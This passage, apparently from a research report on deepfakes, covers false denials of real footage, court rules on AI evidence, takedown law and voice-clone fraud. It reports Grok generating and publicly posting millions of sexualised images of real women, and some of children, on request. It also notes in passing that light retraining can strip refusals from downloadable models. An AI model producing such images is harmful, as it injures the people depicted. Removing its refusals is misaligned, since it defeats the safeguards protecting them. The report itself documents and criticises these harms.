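The service's main advantage over a public detector is that nobody can choose the most convenient verdict before the public sees the others. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, describes a "detection equity gap", because the people who most need such tools often work in languages and conditions the tools weren't designed for. But the service works more slowly than rumours spread, and a few dozen clips is very few when several wars are under way. Neither WITNESS nor anyone else seems to have published how often the teams' verdicts later proved right.

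Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now send genuine footage to the force before publishing it because they expect someone to call it fake. This should help, since the result of a check finished before the denial can be published with the footage. It also means that a person who filmed an atrocity has to spend time, and perhaps money, proving the footage is real, while the denier has to spend neither.

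### The deepfake defence in court

A court can hear witnesses under oath and trace who has held a file, so a bare denial should be less effective there than on social media. But the accused only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Ali also compares the deepfake claim with the older "Trojan horse" defence, in which the accused blames a hidden program for what investigators found on a computer. That defence has sometimes worked, as in 2003, when a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey of attacking an American port's computers although examiners had found no trace of the program he blamed.

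The best-known American attempts to dismiss real footage as fake failed. Guy Reffitt was charged with bringing a handgun to the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, and his lawyer claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked, according to Goldstein and Lohn. Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him, testified, and the jury convicted Reffitt on every count.

In 2023, Tesla was being sued over the death of a driver who had been using its driver-assistance system. Its lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, because his fame made him a target. The video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath, according to Βλαχάκης. Musk would know whether he had made the remarks, so his testimony could address the claim directly. Tesla settled the following year, before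 the case reached a jury.

A California court dealt with the opposite problem, fake footage presented as real, in 2025. Tan and colleagues mention that it rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and sanctioned the side that submitted it. The Alameda County judge had noticed the witness's twitching, repeated expressions and flat voice, and she dismissed the case. The ruling should discourage forgery, but it also gives people who deny real footage a real example to cite. They risk less than forgers do, since Tesla's argument led to a deposition, while the forged video ended its makers' lawsuit.

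American federal courts have no special rule on deepfakes. The committee that drafts the rules of evidence has considered two proposals:

- Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It covers the output of AI, such as a detector's score, more than disputes over whether a video is genuine. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026.
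- A draft Rule 901(c) would address deepfakes directly. A party calling an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee kept this draft in reserve, partly because judges had reported few such disputes.

Neither Rule 707 nor the draft Rule 901(c) is in force, and the rule-making calendar means Rule 707 cannot take effect before December 2027. Under the draft Rule 901(c), saying that "videos can be faked these days" would not be enough to challenge a video, which is the right result. It is less clear whether a flag from one detector would be enough.

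The International Criminal Court faces a harder version of the question because its evidence often comes from war zones and has passed through several apps. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes three stages:

1. The party offering a recording explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in as much detail as its importance warrants.
2. The party objecting gives a concrete reason to suspect this item, such as a contradiction in its history or a credible detector alert. A missing C2PA signature doesn't count.
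3. The judges examine the item in proportion to the doubt. They can order disclosure or expert evidence, give the recording less weight, or exclude it.

However, the court's statute forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. Dashti argues that naming a reason is different from proving it, much as a defendant who plans to claim an alibi must give notice but need not prove innocence. Judges should also not reject an objection as vague if the prosecution holds the original file that the defendant would need to make it specific. These are good answers, but a defendant could still try several detectors and present only the one that raised an alert. Dashti asks whether others can reproduce an alert and how the tool performs on comparable material, but judges would also need to know how many tools the defendant tried.

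No chamber of the court has yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so the proposal is untested. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the defence has succeeded anywhere. Neither Reffitt nor Tesla got a genuine recording thrown out, but even if those two cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 78%. Dashti also points out that a denial can help the party making it without persuading a judge, by delaying a trial or forcing the other side to hire experts.

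### Denials that nobody counts

All known false denials are ones that somebody exposed. When a false denial succeeds, people remember the recording as a fake or an unresolved dispute. The first Tamil Nadu clip may be an example. If it is genuine, nobody has disproved the minister's denial in more than three years, and no case study would list it as a successful false denial.

Some denials may also involve hidden preparation. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes deepfakes for Indian campaigns, told the BBC that a politician's team once asked him to make a deepfake of a real, damaging video so that they could pass the copy off as the original (*AI and deepfakes blur reality in India elections*). A detector that correctly flagged the copy would then have helped discredit the real video.

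People called real recordings fake before AI fakes were common, which makes AI's effect harder to measure. Goldstein and Lohn mention Jim Fouts, a Michigan mayor who called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them. He did this years before anyone could clone a voice with a free app, and his city re-elected him in 2019. A politician who says "AI" today might have said "doctored" ten years ago, so a rise in AI denials would not prove that people deny more recordings than they used to, or that more of their denials succeed.

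Researchers could estimate how often these denials are false by recording them as people make them, before anyone knows which are true. They could log every public figure in one country who calls a recording fake over a year, send each recording to several forensic teams, and track what happens to the figure's support, job or court case. Some recordings would stay unresolved, but the researchers could report how many, which reporters following single cases cannot do.

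## Records on sexual deepfakes and fraud

Most victims of sexual deepfakes and voice fraud never have to argue about whether a recording is real, though that question can decide a trial. A student whose classmate has put her face on a naked body knows the picture is fake, and usually so does everyone who shares it. A company tricked by a cloned voice into sending money often finds out within days. Both harms leave records, such as takedown requests, complaints and bank transfers, but platforms publish little of what they hold.

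### Sexual images that nobody has to believe

From late December 2025, X users flooded Grok with requests to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that such abuse used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. Grok combined them into one. Viewers could tell the pictures were fake without a label, because each came from a chatbot's account in reply to a public request. One woman nevertheless wrote in January, "I didn't give you my permission", and demanded that the picture come down, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

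Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which the harms included isolation and broken relationships as well as distress. That research covers the abuse of intimate images in general, so it can't show how the harm from fakes differs from the harm from real images. But much of the damage doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that posters often add identifying details, which lead to harassment and stalking. Blackmail can also work with a known fake, since the person shown may still pay to keep it from her employer. In November 2026 Wisconsin's consumer protection agency warned that scammers were using realistic altered images to exploit people, according to Kiser (2026), in *Rising A.I. Scams*.

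Viewers may also think less of the person shown. *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, by Hoes, Klüser and Klüser, combines an observational study with an online experiment on sexual deepfakes of politicians. It concludes that people find them hard to dismiss even after learning they are false. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. The result fits the experiment in which a fake speech hurt Nancy Pelosi's standing among viewers who doubted it.

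### Refusal by the generator

The surest way to stop such images is to block them at the generator. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer generate images of real people in revealing clothing. Those limits did not cover Grok's own app or website.

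Three counts cover the periods before and after the restrictions. One comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Period | Material examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
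| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | about 3% |

The counts measure different things, so the fall may overstate how well refusal worked. The January counts included any sexualised picture, even if the person wasn't real or had agreed to it. Fontana and colleagues also couldn't examine pictures that X or its users had already deleted. Still, the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the restrictions probably removed most of the abuse from public view on X.

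They did not remove all of it, and many of the remaining requests asked for small changes, such as a sheer fabric or a different pose, which a filter that looks for words like "naked" will miss. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 confirmed cases, or about 34 each, in what was only a sample of public conversations. Suspending a few persistent accounts would therefore have helped. In June, a report still found explicit deepfakes on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

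The January sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. On 15 January, 29% of these 101 images were still accessible, and images from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

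Refusing requests works only where a company controls the generator. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that fairly light retraining can remove the refusals from a downloadable model, which then runs on a home computer where no company logs its use.

### Blocking copies by fingerprint

Platforms can block copies of an image without deciding whether it is real. StopNCII, a service that the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, lets an adult select an intimate image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes a fingerprint of the image, called a *perceptual hash*, and sends only the fingerprint to the service. Participating platforms compare it with the fingerprints of pictures that users post.

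One common method, PDQ, turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 of them. Meta, which developed PDQ, suggests treating two pictures as copies if they differ in 31 or fewer. A resized or compressed copy therefore still matches, but it would not match the hash in a C2PA record.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service, also called Take It Down, which received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 fingerprints in 2023, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). These figures count submissions and don't measure how many copies platforms blocked. The attacks in the title are attempts to reconstruct a picture from its fingerprint, so the services have to protect the fingerprints too.

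Fingerprint matching works better against leaked photographs than against generated images. The victim needs a copy of the image to submit, and platforms have to take part. An abuser can generate a new picture in a different pose in seconds, and it will have a different fingerprint.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to let people request removal, and to take down the image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part. Under this wording, a platform could ignore a cropped copy until the victim reports it too.

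There was good reason to make removal a legal duty. In an experiment described in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people to X and posed as the people shown. Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images they reported as copyright infringements, but after three weeks it had removed none of the 25 they reported as non-consensual nudity. The difference is too large to be chance, even with 50 images.

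By the May deadline, 15 of 16 apps and platforms had some way to report sexual deepfakes, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Indicator did not test whether reports led to removals. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher, told Indicator that the short deadline and large fines encourage platforms to delete reported content before checking it, which could remove sex workers' consensual material and political speech. Platforms could therefore remove genuine images because of false complaints, and they have no strong reason to check those complaints.

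The 48-hour limit may also be too long to prevent most viewing. Suppose a post gets half of its remaining views every 12 hours (an invented rate). If the victim reports it after a day and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the post has already had 98% of its views. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025), which used platforms' records from 2024 and a simulation, concluded that removals failed to reduce exposure to illegal content. Late removal still helps the victim when, for example, an employer searches for her name a year later.

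Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has begun, mostly against individuals and specialist sites. NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that an American man pleaded guilty in April to publishing sexual deepfakes, the first conviction under the Act. The Justice Department also seized two websites, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

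The FTC warned 12 "nudify" sites that they appeared to be breaking the law, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The agency can seek $53,088 per violation, but by early December no FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Take It Down Act seems to have been reported. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to add their Take It Down figures to their transparency reports. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how often they meet the law's deadline.

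European regulators have moved slowly on Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January and was still gathering evidence in October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation is also unresolved, although an EU ban on nudification tools took effect this month. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that X's three annual risk reports to the Commission never mentioned Grok, and asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just had to enforce its existing rules.

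The best study of whether such pressure reduces the abuse had discouraging results. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with a mix of those forums' other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake sections' trend before the closure. One forum gained 737 more posts a week than expected from this comparison, and a request board on 4chan gained about 3,300 more.

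They conclude that the law and the closure caused increases, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Better generators would also have raised deepfake posting without affecting ordinary pornography, and the first forum's rise began before the vote. The safer conclusion is that the law and the closure did not produce a visible fall in deepfake posting. The data end in September 2025, so they can't show what effect the platform duties have had.

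### Arup and the loss figures

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with convincing deepfakes of the officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud when he later checked with head office.

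The Arup case is famous partly because so few cases are this well documented. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. About 22,000 of roughly a million complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. This is the best official figure for AI's share, but it could be too high or too low, because victims may not know that a voice was cloned and some will blame AI for an ordinary impostor. The category also includes AI-written messages, so the share due to synthetic voices and faces is unknown.

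Larger numbers are usually forecasts. The consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, a figure that depends on an assumption about growth. Full Fact listed scams among eight kinds of potential harm in its British sample but did not measure losses.

### Detectors against a phone call

Cloning a voice can require as little as three seconds of recorded speech. Zhang and colleagues report that systems that recognise customers by voice have error rates of up to 23% against high-quality synthetic speech. Banks can add a detector that checks for synthetic speech during the call.

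Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real customers. These numbers are invented, and the error rates are generous to the detector. The detector would flag 90 clones and about 10,000 real customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged calls would be fraudulent. The bank can't refuse the real customers, so it would have to check flagged callers some other way.

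Remote identity checks have a similar problem. A new customer photographs an identity document and then films their face. A fraudster can hold a mask or a screen up to the camera, or use software that feeds a face-swapped video straight into the app. Tests that cover only masks and screens are weak evidence of how well a check catches video fed in by software. At least half of the open detectors that Pirogov and Artemev tested did little better than guessing on face swaps.

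Vendors of detectors advertise high accuracy and large numbers of blocked attempts, but losses may not fall, since a blocked fraudster can try again or move to another bank. No public independent study seems to have shown that detectors used on calls or in identity checks reduce losses. A bank could test this by switching a detector on for a random half of its customers and comparing the money each group loses over a year.

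### Calling back

The simplest alternative is to hang up and call the person on a number already on file. This would almost certainly have stopped the Arup transfers, and it works however good the fake is. It also protects against fraud that involves no synthetic media. American businesses reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to criminals who posed as bosses or suppliers, mostly by email, where a deepfake detector doesn't help.

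Asking a question that only the real person can answer works in much the same way. In 2024 a Ferrari executive doubted a caller who sounded like the chief executive, so he asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

Call-backs can fail because fraudsters demand secrecy and speed to prevent them, a frightened parent may not think to make one, and criminals can sometimes take over a phone number. Nobody seems to have tested call-backs against deepfake fraud in a trial, so the case for them rests on how they work and on cases like these two. But that case is stronger than the one for detectors, because better voice generators don't make call-backs less reliable. Detectors may still help people decide which calls need a call-back.

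### Where denial does matter

General warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real political clips, but they are good advice for a finance department. An employee who wrongly doubts a real request from the boss can call to check and loses five minutes. Someone who films a bombing has no equally quick way to prove the footage is real, and wrongly doubting it can do much more harm.

Denial matters more when a recording is evidence of what a customer or a suspect did. A customer who regrets a transfer made by phone can claim that a voice clone made the call, and the bank has to prove otherwise. Banks don't seem to publish how often this happens.

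Doubt about whether an intimate image is real can protect the victim. A woman whose real photographs have leaked can say that they are fake, and people may believe her. She can still get help under the Take It Down Act, which covers both real and AI-made images. For the same reason, an abuser gains little under the Act by claiming that a real picture is AI-made.

Images of child sexual abuse are an exception because it matters whether they are real. American law treats pictures of real children more severely than some wholly synthetic ones, so a defendant has a reason to claim that real pictures are AI-generated. Investigators also need to know whether there is a child to rescue, and convincing fakes take time away from finding real victims.
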